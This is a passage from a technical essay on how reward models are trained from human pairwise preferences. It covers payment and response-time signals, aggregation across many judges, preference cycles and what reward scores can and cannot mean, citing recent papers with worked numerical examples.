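Whitfill and Slocum also trained full-sized language models on the real data. The models trained with and without payments chose the preferred response about equally often on new pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). When they weighted the pairs by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained with payments did worse on style (55.6%, against 66.7% for the model trained without them) and slightly better on substance. We would expect this pattern if a model learns from payments which improvements are worth making at the expense of others.

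Still, when payments and win rates conflict, we can't assume that the payments measure strength of preference correctly. The annotators only said what they would pay and didn't actually pay it. The method assumes that an improvement worth $5 is as valuable as five improvements worth $1 each. It also divides each annotator's payments by their standard deviation to adjust for how freely that annotator spends. In other experiments, Butler and colleagues tried to measure strength of preference in money and found systematic discrepancies between the amounts and people's choices. Prices and choices can even rank options differently, as they do for safe bets and long shots.

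### Response times and reward models

Response times are easier to collect than payments, because annotation software can record them without asking anyone an extra question. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses them only to rank comparisons. It assumes that, among several comparisons by the same annotator, the faster ones reflect stronger preferences, and it trains the reward model to give those pairs larger score gaps. Because the method compares response times only within each annotator, it does not treat fast readers as having stronger preferences.

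The training objective applies Luce's ratio rule to comparisons instead of responses. Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the model gives them score gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The probability of the observed order, with both gaps above zero, is

$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1}\approx 0.42$$

If the model had given the slower choice the larger gap, the probability would have been only 0.17, so training favours giving the larger gap to the faster choice. With a single comparison, the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

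Kaufmann and colleagues also propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a model has learned distances. It is the correlation, across pairs of items, between the absolute difference in true utility and the absolute difference in predicted utility. Shifting or stretching the scores doesn't change it. A result of 1 means that the distances are correct up to a common multiplier, and Kaufmann and colleagues interpret 0 as no learning of distances.

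Intermediate values are harder to interpret. Suppose the true utilities of three responses are 0, 1 and 5, and a model gives them evenly spaced scores of 1, 2 and 3. The true distances are 1, 4 and 5, and the predicted distances are 1, 1 and 2. Their correlation is 0.69 even though the model has learned only the order, because the best and worst responses are the farthest apart on any scale. The measure also ignores the direction of preferences, so a model that reversed every preference could still score 1. Above all, it requires the true utilities, which researchers have only when they create the data themselves.

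In tests with invented utilities and simulated response times, ResponseRank recovered the distances between utilities better than Bradley–Terry. With 61 to 83% of the data, it also matched the accuracy that Bradley–Terry reached with all of it. But the simulations assumed that stronger preferences produce faster choices, so they could only show that the method works if that assumption is true.

Real response times gave poor results. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four judgements of each pair. They suggest the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, assess several qualities and write justifications. The workers' ratings of strength ("slight" or "clear") improved the result on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which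 could easily have been chance.

The signal that worked best was agreement among the four workers, which improved the result by 3 points. Agreement is a choice frequency, so the improvement shows that frequencies contain useful information that developers lose when they treat every label alike. That information may not be about strength of preference, since workers would also agree more often when the better response was easy to identify.

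Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a more detailed account of how people decide, called a drift-diffusion model. A judge gathers noisy evidence about two responses, and the running total drifts towards the better one. The judge chooses when the total reaches a threshold. If $s$ is the speed of the drift, which the model equates with strength of preference, and $a$ is the height of the threshold, then

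$$\text{log-odds}=2as \qquad\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a\,\tanh(as)}{s}$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If we ignore the times and keep the threshold fixed, this is the Bradley–Terry model. But the score gap now depends on the judge's caution as well as on strength of preference.

Suppose one judge has a preference strength of 1.1 and a threshold of 1, while another has a preference strength of 0.55 and a threshold of 2. The log-odds are 2.2 for both, so both pick the better response 90% of the time. The first takes 0.73 units of time on average and the second takes 2.9. Their response times show that the first has a stronger preference and the second is taking more care.

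Response times also remain informative when choices are nearly certain. With a threshold of 1, the average time is 0.43 at a win rate of 99% and 0.29 at 99.9%. A developer would need thousands of labels to tell the two win rates apart, but the average time is about a third shorter at the higher one. Sawarni and colleagues show that estimates based on choices alone quickly lose accuracy as preferences get stronger, and that adding response times greatly reduces the problem. They confirmed this on a data set of computer-generated images, but again with simulated choices and times. Real response times include reading time, which they note may depend on the text. For long responses, reading could take far longer than deciding.

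Even perfect measurements of response time would not fully separate strength from ease. In this model, the choice depends on the difference in value relative to the noise in the evidence. If a second pair had twice the difference in value and twice the noise, and the judge doubled the threshold, both pairs would produce the same choices and response times. We could distinguish them only by assuming that the judge kept the same threshold, or by learning about the noise in some other way.

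### Separating strength from ease

The most direct way to separate the effects of ease and stakes is to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Butler and colleagues varied how easy the difference was to see by rearranging their pictures, and the choice rates changed. The complementary test would vary how much is at stake without making the difference any easier to see.

For example, an experimenter could write two answers about a child's medicine, one giving the correct dose of 5 ml and the other 50 ml. Two answers about a cake could likewise call for 5 ml or 50 ml of vanilla extract. Judges would know the correct amounts in advance, so the error would be equally easy to recognise in both pairs. Each pair could come in a short version and a long version with the error in the middle of a paragraph.

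If choice frequency depended only on strength, the medicine pairs would have higher win rates than the cake pairs, and length would make no difference. If it depended only on ease, win rates would vary with length but not with subject. Strength and ease probably both matter, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes to the score gap. Each judge would have to see many pairs of every type, because otherwise a lower win rate might mean that the judges disagreed.

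The experimenter would also need a measure of strength of preference that did not depend on whether judges found the error. After the judges chose, the experimenter could tell them exactly how the two answers differed, then ask how much the difference mattered or what they would pay to correct it. Asking them separately how confident they had been would help keep them from reporting confidence as strength.

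People may read more carefully when a child's health is at stake, which would raise the win rates in the medicine pairs even if their preferences were no stronger. Response times could help to reveal this. In the drift-diffusion model, extra caution makes choices slower and more reliable, while a stronger preference makes them faster.

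## Whether many judges' choices fit on one scale

On all three readings, a reward model gives each response one number, but the labels it is trained on usually come from many people. These numbers can fit the pooled choices exactly without describing any one person's choices. In other cases, no set of numbers fits the pooled choices.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 60% of judges prefer answer A by 1 unit, 40% prefer answer B by 5 units, and each judge always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry score favours A by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average preference favours B by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. The labels would be the same if the majority had the stronger preferences.

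Each of these judges always makes the same choice, so their choices contain no information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose instead that each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with their own gap between A and B. The majority then pick A 73% of the time and the minority less than 1%, so A wins only 44% of the pooled comparisons and B scores 0.24 higher. B is also higher in the average of the judges' preferences, but by much more. If the majority prefer A by 2 units instead of 1, A wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though B is still 0.8 higher on average.

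The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it 99.3% of the time, so someone who prefers it by 50 can hardly pick it more often. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that, unless the link function is a straight line, two populations can produce the same win rates but have different average preference strengths, even with only two responses.

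Averaging strengths also assumes that a unit means the same thing for every judge, which we can't establish from their choices. Someone who takes the choice-tendency reading can therefore avoid averaging and treat 0.41 as describing proportions in a group, as in Thurstone's Case II.

The difference can still matter to the people who use the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. These customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students then lose advice they need to work out whether they can afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues think catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be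 dangerous, so they don't conclude that strong feelings should always win.

### What the pooled score ranks

Income is an example of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are the criterion a judge was applying, the day of the week, and random wavering. They prove that Bradley–Terry training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other candidates, and the reward scores rank the responses by Borda count.

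The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, as it did in Bradley's calculation for the taste tests. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so its actual win rate must also be higher.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, random pairing, and a score for each response that training can adjust freely. With uneven pairing, the scores need not follow the raw win rates. A neural network also cannot adjust each score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. The Borda count therefore describes the result of ideal training, which real training only approximates.

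Even ideal training can score a response above one that most voters prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with five voters, two of whom put response R first and three of whom put response B first. B wins 60% of the comparisons between them. Suppose the developer also collects comparisons with a third response, G, which the first two voters rank between R and B and the other three rank last. R wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with G, an average of 70%. B wins 60% against each opponent, so its average is 60%. Bradley–Terry training then puts R about 0.3 above B and predicts that R wins 58% of their comparisons, although three of the five voters still prefer B.

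There is a case for ranking R first, because it is everybody's first or second choice, while two of the five rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability in this way. But B would come first if the developer reduced the labels for each pair to a single majority label before training, as many do, because B wins both of its majority votes. Carla, Dario and Eve could also put B first by falsely claiming to prefer G to R, which would lower R's average to 40%.

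A response can also get the highest score because it is broadly acceptable, even if nobody particularly wants it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average value is 1.33 for the long and short summaries and 1 for the medium one. If each reader's choices follow Bradley–Terry, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest score by a tiny margin. If readers always pick the summary they value more, it beats each of the others two thirds of the time, and its score is 0.69 higher than theirs.

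The ranking can also depend on which candidates the developer samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of judge values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value. It also gets the highest score if the third response makes up 2% of the candidates, but the first response scores higher if that share is 4%. More labels would not help, because the result already assumes an unlimited number.

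Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning valued each of the four answers. The average value was highest for "not at all likely", but the Borda count ranked the second-least-likely answer first, even though it was the second or third preference in each group. A moderate change in the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner. The researchers' estimates assume a Luce-type choice rule, so the averages are only as reliable as that rule. Also, the survey asked people about their own plans, which is different from asking them to judge responses.

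Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores follow the order of average value when judges' departures from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each response, with a mild restriction on the distribution's shape. This condition resembles Thurstone's equal dispersions. The example of the mild majority violates it because judges differ much more about B than about A. The result also covers only the order of the scores, so it does not show that the distances between them match differences in average strength.

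### Whether the labels reveal the mixture

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between a single pair of responses cannot show whether the judges fall into camps. If the judges split evenly, each may be wavering, they may form two equally large camps with fixed, opposite preferences, or they may all consider the responses equal and guess.

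Asking the same judge twice separates wavering from lasting disagreement. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the chance that two different judges give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one judge gives different answers on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by

$$\tau = 2(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

When A wins 60% of comparisons, two judges disagree 48% of the time. If the judges form two fixed camps, nobody contradicts themselves and τ is 0.96. If every judge wavers instead, picking A 60% of the time, each contradicts themselves as often as they disagree with others, and τ is zero. The developer can find hidden ties by letting judges decline to choose.

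The formula assumes that only a judge's stable attitude links their first and second answers. But judges who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make an undecided judge appear to have a firm preference. Even a perfect measurement of τ would show only how divided the judges are, because two fixed camps produce the same τ whether their members care a little or a lot.

Repeated labels are also expensive. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, 512 anonymous labels for a pair, with up to 64 repeats and 64 answers that allowed abstention, were enough to separate the three explanations reliably. Real data sets have far too few labels per pair for this, so a developer would have to combine information across pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that if judges' values depend on known features in a simple way, two comparisons per judge can identify the whole distribution of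 judges' types, but one cannot.

Comparisons among three or more responses can sometimes reveal a mixture of judges without repeats, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry judges does not generally fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose every judge follows the model exactly, but half have scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other half are indifferent and guess. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 69% of the time each. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but A actually does so 74% of the time. Such a misfit is not enough to identify a mixture, since unequal ambiguity can also produce one.

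Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models designed to detect hidden context. One version gives each response a mean and a standard deviation and predicts choices with a normal curve, so it is in effect Thurstone's Case III fitted by a neural network. In tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for a model trained on the helpfulness labels and 77% for one trained on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for one trained on both sets without marking which was which.

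Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how the hidden criterion affected responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They checked how often ordinary reward models scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained on harmlessness labels did so for 4% of prompts, the one trained on helpfulness labels for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%. Another version of their method estimates a more flexible distribution of values for each response. Scoring responses by the low end of that distribution reduced the rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This shows that pairwise data can contain usable evidence of disagreement even when the disagreement is unlabelled. That evidence is only a wide spread of estimated values, though, and a response may have a wide spread because it is hard to judge as well as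 because judges apply rival criteria.

### Cycles

Suppose that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, each two thirds of the time. The odds are 2 to 1 in every comparison, so the log-odds around the loop add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any three scores,

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)=0$$

No scores can reproduce these choices. At best, Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

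Patterns like this are called Condorcet cycles, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described them in the eighteenth century. They can arise even when every judge is consistent. The 210 judges, split equally among three fixed rankings, produce this cycle.

The sum around a loop also detects failures milder than a cycle, where the majority preferences have a consistent order but still don't fit Bradley–Terry. In the mixture with the indifferent judges, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, yet the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.55 instead of zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a measure based on such loops of three options, which is zero exactly when the preferences fit Bradley–Terry. The five voters are another case, since their majority votes rank B above R above G, but Bradley–Terry training puts R first.

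Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how cycles interact with which responses a network's internal representation keeps distinct. They measure how much a reward model's loss exceeds that of a model that predicts every pooled win rate exactly, and divide this excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from differences between responses that the representation discards. The agreement cost is the remainder, which arises because the scores do not match the win rates between responses that the representation keeps distinct.

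Their example uses the two-thirds cycle. If the representation doesn't distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, they must share a score. One of them beats $y_2$ two thirds of the time and the other one third. These rates average to 50%, so the cycle disappears. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle reappears and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the total is the same.

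Dong and colleagues measured both parts on three data sets. In Jester, people rated jokes on a continuous scale; in Sushi, they ranked types of sushi; and in MT-Bench, they judged chatbot dialogues. The researchers turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise choices. As they added dimensions to the representation, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which they take to mean that a representation can be too rich.

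The rise in agreement cost is informative, but the conclusion about the total is doubtful. A reward model with a richer representation can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so its best fit to the same data can't be worse. If the total rose, the fitting procedure must have fallen short of the best fit. The agreement cost also includes failures milder than cycles, such as the mixture with the indifferent judges, so it isn't a count of cycles.

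### Near-duplicates

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is offered. Debreu's objection involves a failure of this axiom that may not show up in pairwise data at all. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose a train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so they are equally likely to choose either option in each of the three pairs. By the axiom, they should choose each option a third of the time when all three are available. Much more plausibly, they would still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, which would raise the odds of the train over the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

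Bradley–Terry fits the commuter's pairwise choices perfectly, with equal scores for all three options and a loop sum of zero. It fails only when the commuter chooses from all three at once, which judges who always compare two responses never do. If one near-duplicate is slightly better than the other, as with Savage's two bicycles, pairwise choices can reveal a problem, but only if judges compare all three pairs.

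Near-duplicates can still distort pairwise training when the choices do not fit a single scale. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose a developer adds a paraphrase of $y_2$ to the two-thirds cycle, and judges treat it like the original. The average win rate becomes 56% for $y_1$, 50% for both versions of $y_2$, and 44% for $y_3$. The three original responses tied before, but $y_1$ now comes first because the response it usually beats appears twice.

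One remedy, which Halpern and colleagues attribute to Procaccia and others, gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. This keeps the scores stable when someone adds a paraphrase, provided that small changes to a response only slightly affect judges' choices. However, the scores then depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity.

### Models without a single scale

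Some researchers have given up the single scale. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues use a model that compares two responses and predicts which one judges will prefer. They treat training as a game between two language models, where each does better when judges prefer its responses to the other's. They aim for a language model that does as well as possible against its most difficult opponent.

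With no limit on drift, the solution for the two-thirds cycle is to write each response a third of the time. A model that does this wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, whereas one that always wrote $y_1$ would lose to $y_3$ two thirds of the time. If one response beats every other, the solution is to always write it. For the five voters that response is B, whereas Bradley–Terry training would choose R.

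Nash learning drops the single scale, but it still doesn't recover strength of preference. If 60% of judges mildly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B, it writes A every time. It uses only pairwise win rates, which don't show how strongly people preferred their choices or why they made them. However, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, if judges follow Bradley–Terry and each supplies one comparison, Nash learning's worst-case loss of average value is about as small as any method can guarantee. When choices respond sharply to value, the worst-case loss from Bradley–Terry scores is at least about twice as large.

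Predicting every pair separately is slow when there are many candidates. The General Preference Model, by Zhang and colleagues, instead gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest case, we can picture this list as a position on a circle. The log-odds of one response over another are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a third of a turn apart and the constant is about 0.8, the log-odds for each step round the circle are 0.8 × sin 120°, or about 0.69. This is log 2, so the model can reproduce the cycle exactly.

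The circle cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three. The three would have to lie within half a turn of it in the same direction, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that more dimensions can help, but that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. They add an ordinary score difference to a circular part, so that a response that beats everything can have a high score while the circular part describes the cycle among the others.

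Their combined model improved results on RewardBench 2 by 1.23% with one small language model. The gain suggests the extra part is useful, but not that people have cyclic preferences. If half the judges are indifferent and half follow Bradley–Terry, their pooled log-odds can be split into a score difference and a remainder. The remainder is 0.18 for each step of a loop from A to B to C and back to A, even though none of these judges prefers C to A. A circular part may therefore be a correction for pooling different people's choices.

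### How often cycles occur

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) examines when a reward model can represent a group's preferences, and Dong and colleagues cite it for a proof that a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain in large problems. This doesn't mean that any particular three responses are likely to form a cycle, because a large problem contains many groups of three. Even ten responses contain 120. If three judges rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. Real judges agree more than random ones do, which should make any particular cycle rarer.

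Experiments on models that can represent cycles don't show how common cycles are either. Huang and colleagues built cycles into their synthetic test data, so those tests show only that a model can learn cycles if they are present. The results on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench measure overall misfit, and a few strong cycles could produce the same misfit as many mild departures from Bradley–Terry.

Counting cycles directly would take much more data than developers usually collect. With one label per pair, apparent cycles are common even when Bradley–Terry is exactly true. Three equally good responses produce one a quarter of the time. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, single labels form a cycle in 11% of cases. Distinguishing a win rate of two thirds from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 36 labels, so testing all three pairs in a suspected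 cycle takes more than 100.

### What a failure of fit shows

A poor fit is evidence against a single scale shared by all the judges, but only weak evidence about individual judges. In the Jester and Sushi data, the pairwise choices came from each person's own ratings or ranking, so no individual's choices could form a cycle. The combined choices fitted one scale badly because the judges differed from one another.

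The misfit also does not show whether the judges' preferences had degrees, because the agreement cost rose both in the Jester data, where people gave jokes graded ratings, and in the Sushi data, where they only ranked items. Someone who believes in graded desires can therefore accept every failure described here and say that each judge has their own scale.

A cycle in one judge's repeated choices would be more serious, because pooling different judges' choices could not explain it. It would be evidence against the view that the judge gives each response a single value and compares those values. The judge might still have graded desires for several things, such as accuracy, brevity and warmth, and attend to different ones in different comparisons. Or, if preferences are more basic than desires, the preferences might come in degrees.

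A good fit does not prove that each judge has a consistent scale. The judges with rankings and no strengths fitted Bradley–Terry exactly, as did the commuter's pairwise choices, and with only two responses to a prompt the fit is guaranteed. To learn whether individuals have consistent scales, a developer would need each judge to compare several responses to the same prompt more than once, and would then have to fit a separate model to each judge's choices. Shirali and colleagues note that separate reward models are costly to train and store. Even if they all fitted well, the developer would still need a rule for combining them into one language model, and the judges might disagree about which rule to use.

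## What a reward model's output can and cannot be taken to say

People who use a reward model usually see its scores but not the choices it was trained on. They say things like "this response scores 3" or "the average rose by 1". The table lists six such statements. Its last two columns show what each could mean if the reward model was trained in the usual way, on choices between two responses to the same prompt.

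| Statement | What it requires | As a claim about choices | As a claim about strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This response scores 3" | A zero point with a meaning | Nothing | Nothing |
| "A beats B by 2" | Accurate predictions for the pair | Judges pick A 88% of the time | A difference of 2 units, if the noise is the same for every pair |
| "That gap is twice this one" | The right link function | The log-odds are twice as large | Twice the difference, under the same condition |
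| "This answer scores higher than that answer to another prompt" | Judgements that connect the two prompts | Nothing | Nothing |
| "The average rose by 1" | The same prompts before and after | The log-odds of new responses over old ones average 1 | An average gain of 1 unit, if the unit is the same for every prompt and judge |
| "Anything below 0 is bad" | A zero point that separates good from bad | Nothing | Nothing |

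The claim that A beats B by 2 is the easiest to defend, because anyone can test it by collecting more labels for the pair. The claim that one gap is twice another is riskier. Doubling a gap squares the odds that A wins, but it doesn't double the number of people who pick A. Gaps of 1 and 2, for example, correspond to win rates of 73% and 88%. The claim also depends on the logistic curve being the right link function.

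Someone who takes the fitting-device reading needs neither of the last two columns. They can use any rule that works, including a cut-off at 0, provided they have tested it on the kind of prompt they will use it on. They would then be rejecting a response because of the test result rather than because its score is negative.

### A separate constant for each prompt

A different constant can be added to a reward model's scores for each prompt without changing how well they fit the training labels. Suppose a model scores two answers about cleaning a kettle at 2.3 and 1.2, and two answers about pensions at 1.5 and −0.6. Adding 10 to both pension scores leaves the gap between them at 2.1, so the predicted win rate and the training loss stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point and concludes that a reward model is "not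 an absolute measurement device".

Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift also gives the same result, because the extra 10 cancels. Some algorithms remove the constant explicitly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wang and colleagues use with their ranking-based rewards, has the language model write several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each response's score.

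Other uses of the scores do give different results. A filter that keeps every response scoring above 2 used to keep one kettle answer, and now keeps both pension answers as well. A developer who kept the two highest-scoring responses of the four used to get the better answer to each question, but now gets both pension answers and no kettle answer. The average of the four scores rises from 1.1 to 6.1.

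Models trained on the same labels can end up with different constants added to their scores, even if nobody adds them deliberately. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including methods that train several scoring layers and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. If one layer gives the kettle answers 2.3 and 1.2 and another gives them 12.3 and 11.2, the layers seem to disagree widely although they make the same prediction. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls the average of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. A score of zero then means roughly halfway between the two responses the judge saw, so the preferred response would tend to get a positive score even if both gave the dangerous advice to mix vinegar with bleach.

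The constants cancel when a developer compares average scores on the same prompts before and after training, but not if the mix of prompts changes. If pension answers score 10 higher than kettle answers, and the share of pension prompts grows by 10 percentage points, the average rises by 1 without any answer improving. Even on a fixed set of prompts, an average rise of 1 can imply very different win rates. If the gain is 1 on every prompt, the new responses should beat the old ones 73% of the time. If it is 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the others, they should win only 55% of the time. Both figures also come from the same reward model that was used in training, so a developer needs fresh labels to find out whether judges agree.

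### Giving zero a meaning

Scores can have a meaningful zero if judges can reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds this option to the standard model and fixes its score at zero. A response's score is then the log-odds that a judge picks it rather than rejecting everything.

Suppose that, out of 100 judges, 60 pick A, 30 pick B and 10 reject both. A's score is log(60/10), or 1.79, and B's is log(30/10), or 1.10. On a harder prompt, 20 judges pick C, 10 pick D and 70 reject both, which gives C a score of −1.25 and D a score of −1.95. The gap is 0.69 on each prompt, because the more popular response wins two to one among the judges who pick something. Ordinary pairwise labels would be the same for both prompts, so they would not show that most judges found C and D unacceptable. Some developers already collect this information but discard it. Rho and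 Lee mention HelpSteer2-Preference, a public data set that let annotators mark that neither response was valid. Its creators used the mark only to remove those pairs.

The zero point still depends on the prompt, since people may accept a flawed poem more readily than a flawed dosage. A positive score means that a response meets the standard for its own prompt. The zero point also depends on the proportion of rejections in the data. If a developer doubled the ratio of rejections to picks to balance the data, every score would fall by log 2, or 0.69. Because the method relies on Luce's choice axiom, adding a near-duplicate of A could also shift the scores. Rho and Lee partly concede this when they say that correlated alternatives would need a richer model.

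Even when zero is well defined, a score above it is less reliable if a developer picked it as the highest of many. Rho and Lee tested this on movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier plus random noise in place of human judges. On 1,000 prompts, the reward model scored 104 unacceptable reviews above zero when the system wrote one review per prompt, and 210 when it picked the highest-scoring of 32. Average quality also rose, but the highest of 32 scores is more likely to be an overestimate. Rho and Lee compensated by raising the threshold from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32. With up to two batches of 16 and the higher threshold, 63 unacceptable reviews passed.

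With a rejection option, judges compare each response with the bar for its prompt. Judges could also compare responses to different prompts, which would link the constants directly. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt, and argue that comparing across prompts can improve a reward model. But a judge choosing between a good answer about kettles and a mediocre eulogy needs some standard that covers both, and different judges may use different standards.

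In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoid that question by using users' reactions. They took 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations and had a language model sort the user's next message after each one into one of four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. They trained a reward model to predict the level, then tested whether responses that users liked outscored responses that users disliked, even across different prompts. Their model did this much better than conventional reward models trained on pairs. The comparison favoured their model because its training and test labels came from the same procedure, but the conventional models' poor results are what we would expect if nothing in their training fixed the constants.

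### A separate unit for each prompt

Adding a constant on one prompt is harmless for reinforcement learning, but changing the unit is not. Sun and colleagues write the win probability as

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{b}\right)$$

where $u$ is a response's value and $b$ is the size of the random variation in how judges see it. They point out that $b$ can be absorbed into the values, which is what a reward model does, because its score gap estimates the whole fraction. If $b$ is the same everywhere, this only changes the unit. If it differs between prompts, each prompt has its own unit.

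Suppose the better answer is worth 2 units more than the worse one on both the kettle prompt and the pension prompt. Judges largely agree about kettles, so $b$ is 1, but they disagree more about pensions, so $b$ is 2. The score gap is then 2 for kettles and 1 for pensions, and the win rates are 88% and 73%. If the language model wrote the two answers to each prompt equally often before training, and β is 1, the trained model writes the better answer 7.4 times as often as the worse one for kettles and 2.7 times as often for pensions.

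The smaller gap also matters when improving on one prompt makes the language model worse on another. Suppose a change makes the better kettle answer 10 percentage points more likely and the better pension answer 15 points less likely. The total score changes by 0.10 × 2 − 0.15 × 1 = +0.05, so training favours the change. But both differences in value are 2, so the total value changes by 0.10 × 2 − 0.15 × 2 = −0.1. This is an error for anyone who wanted the scores to measure how much better the answers are, though someone who takes the choice-tendency reading need not call it one, since the scores describe the judges' odds correctly.

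Smaller gaps can also slow training. Halving every gap between scores on a prompt cuts their variance to a quarter, which raises the lower bound Razin and colleagues proved on training time by a factor of about 1.6. The variance also depends on which responses the language model tends to write, so, as Razin and colleagues note, the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one language model's responses and almost equal scores to another's.

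GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes differences in unit as well as in constant. Four responses with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Judges should prefer each response to the one scored just below it 73% of the time in the first group, but only 52% of the time in the second. Training therefore gives equal weight to a prompt where judges have a clear favourite and one where they are almost indifferent. Wang and colleagues want differences between rewards to be proportional to differences in quality, but after the division this can hold only within a prompt.

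### Whether gaps predict choices

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted win rates match the actual rates on average. For example, among all pairs whose scores differ by 2, judges should pick the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sort the predictions into ranges, find the difference between the average prediction and the actual rate in each range, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each range. If a model predicts 85% for 100 pairs and is right about 70 of them, the error for that group is 15 percentage points.

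Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2. Each prompt in their test has four responses, one of them correct, and they used Luce's ratio rule to turn the four scores into probabilities. Models with better calibration also tended to be more accurate, but the match was imperfect. It was closest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in a mathematical answer can make the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide. (The formula in their appendix divides raw scores instead of exponentials. This is probably a misprint, because adding 10 to every score would then change the probabilities.)

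These labels record which answer is correct, not how many people would choose it. If 60% of people would pick a popular misconception, a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would score the misconception higher and fail the item. The study therefore shows how well scores predict correctness, but it doesn't test whether they represent people's tendency to choose one answer over another.

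*RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 10 percentage points on the original RewardBench, for reward models built on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models mostly predicted win rates near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. The researchers preferred settings with errors below 5 points on their validation data, so the results reflect what careful tuning can achieve more than they reflect typical calibration.

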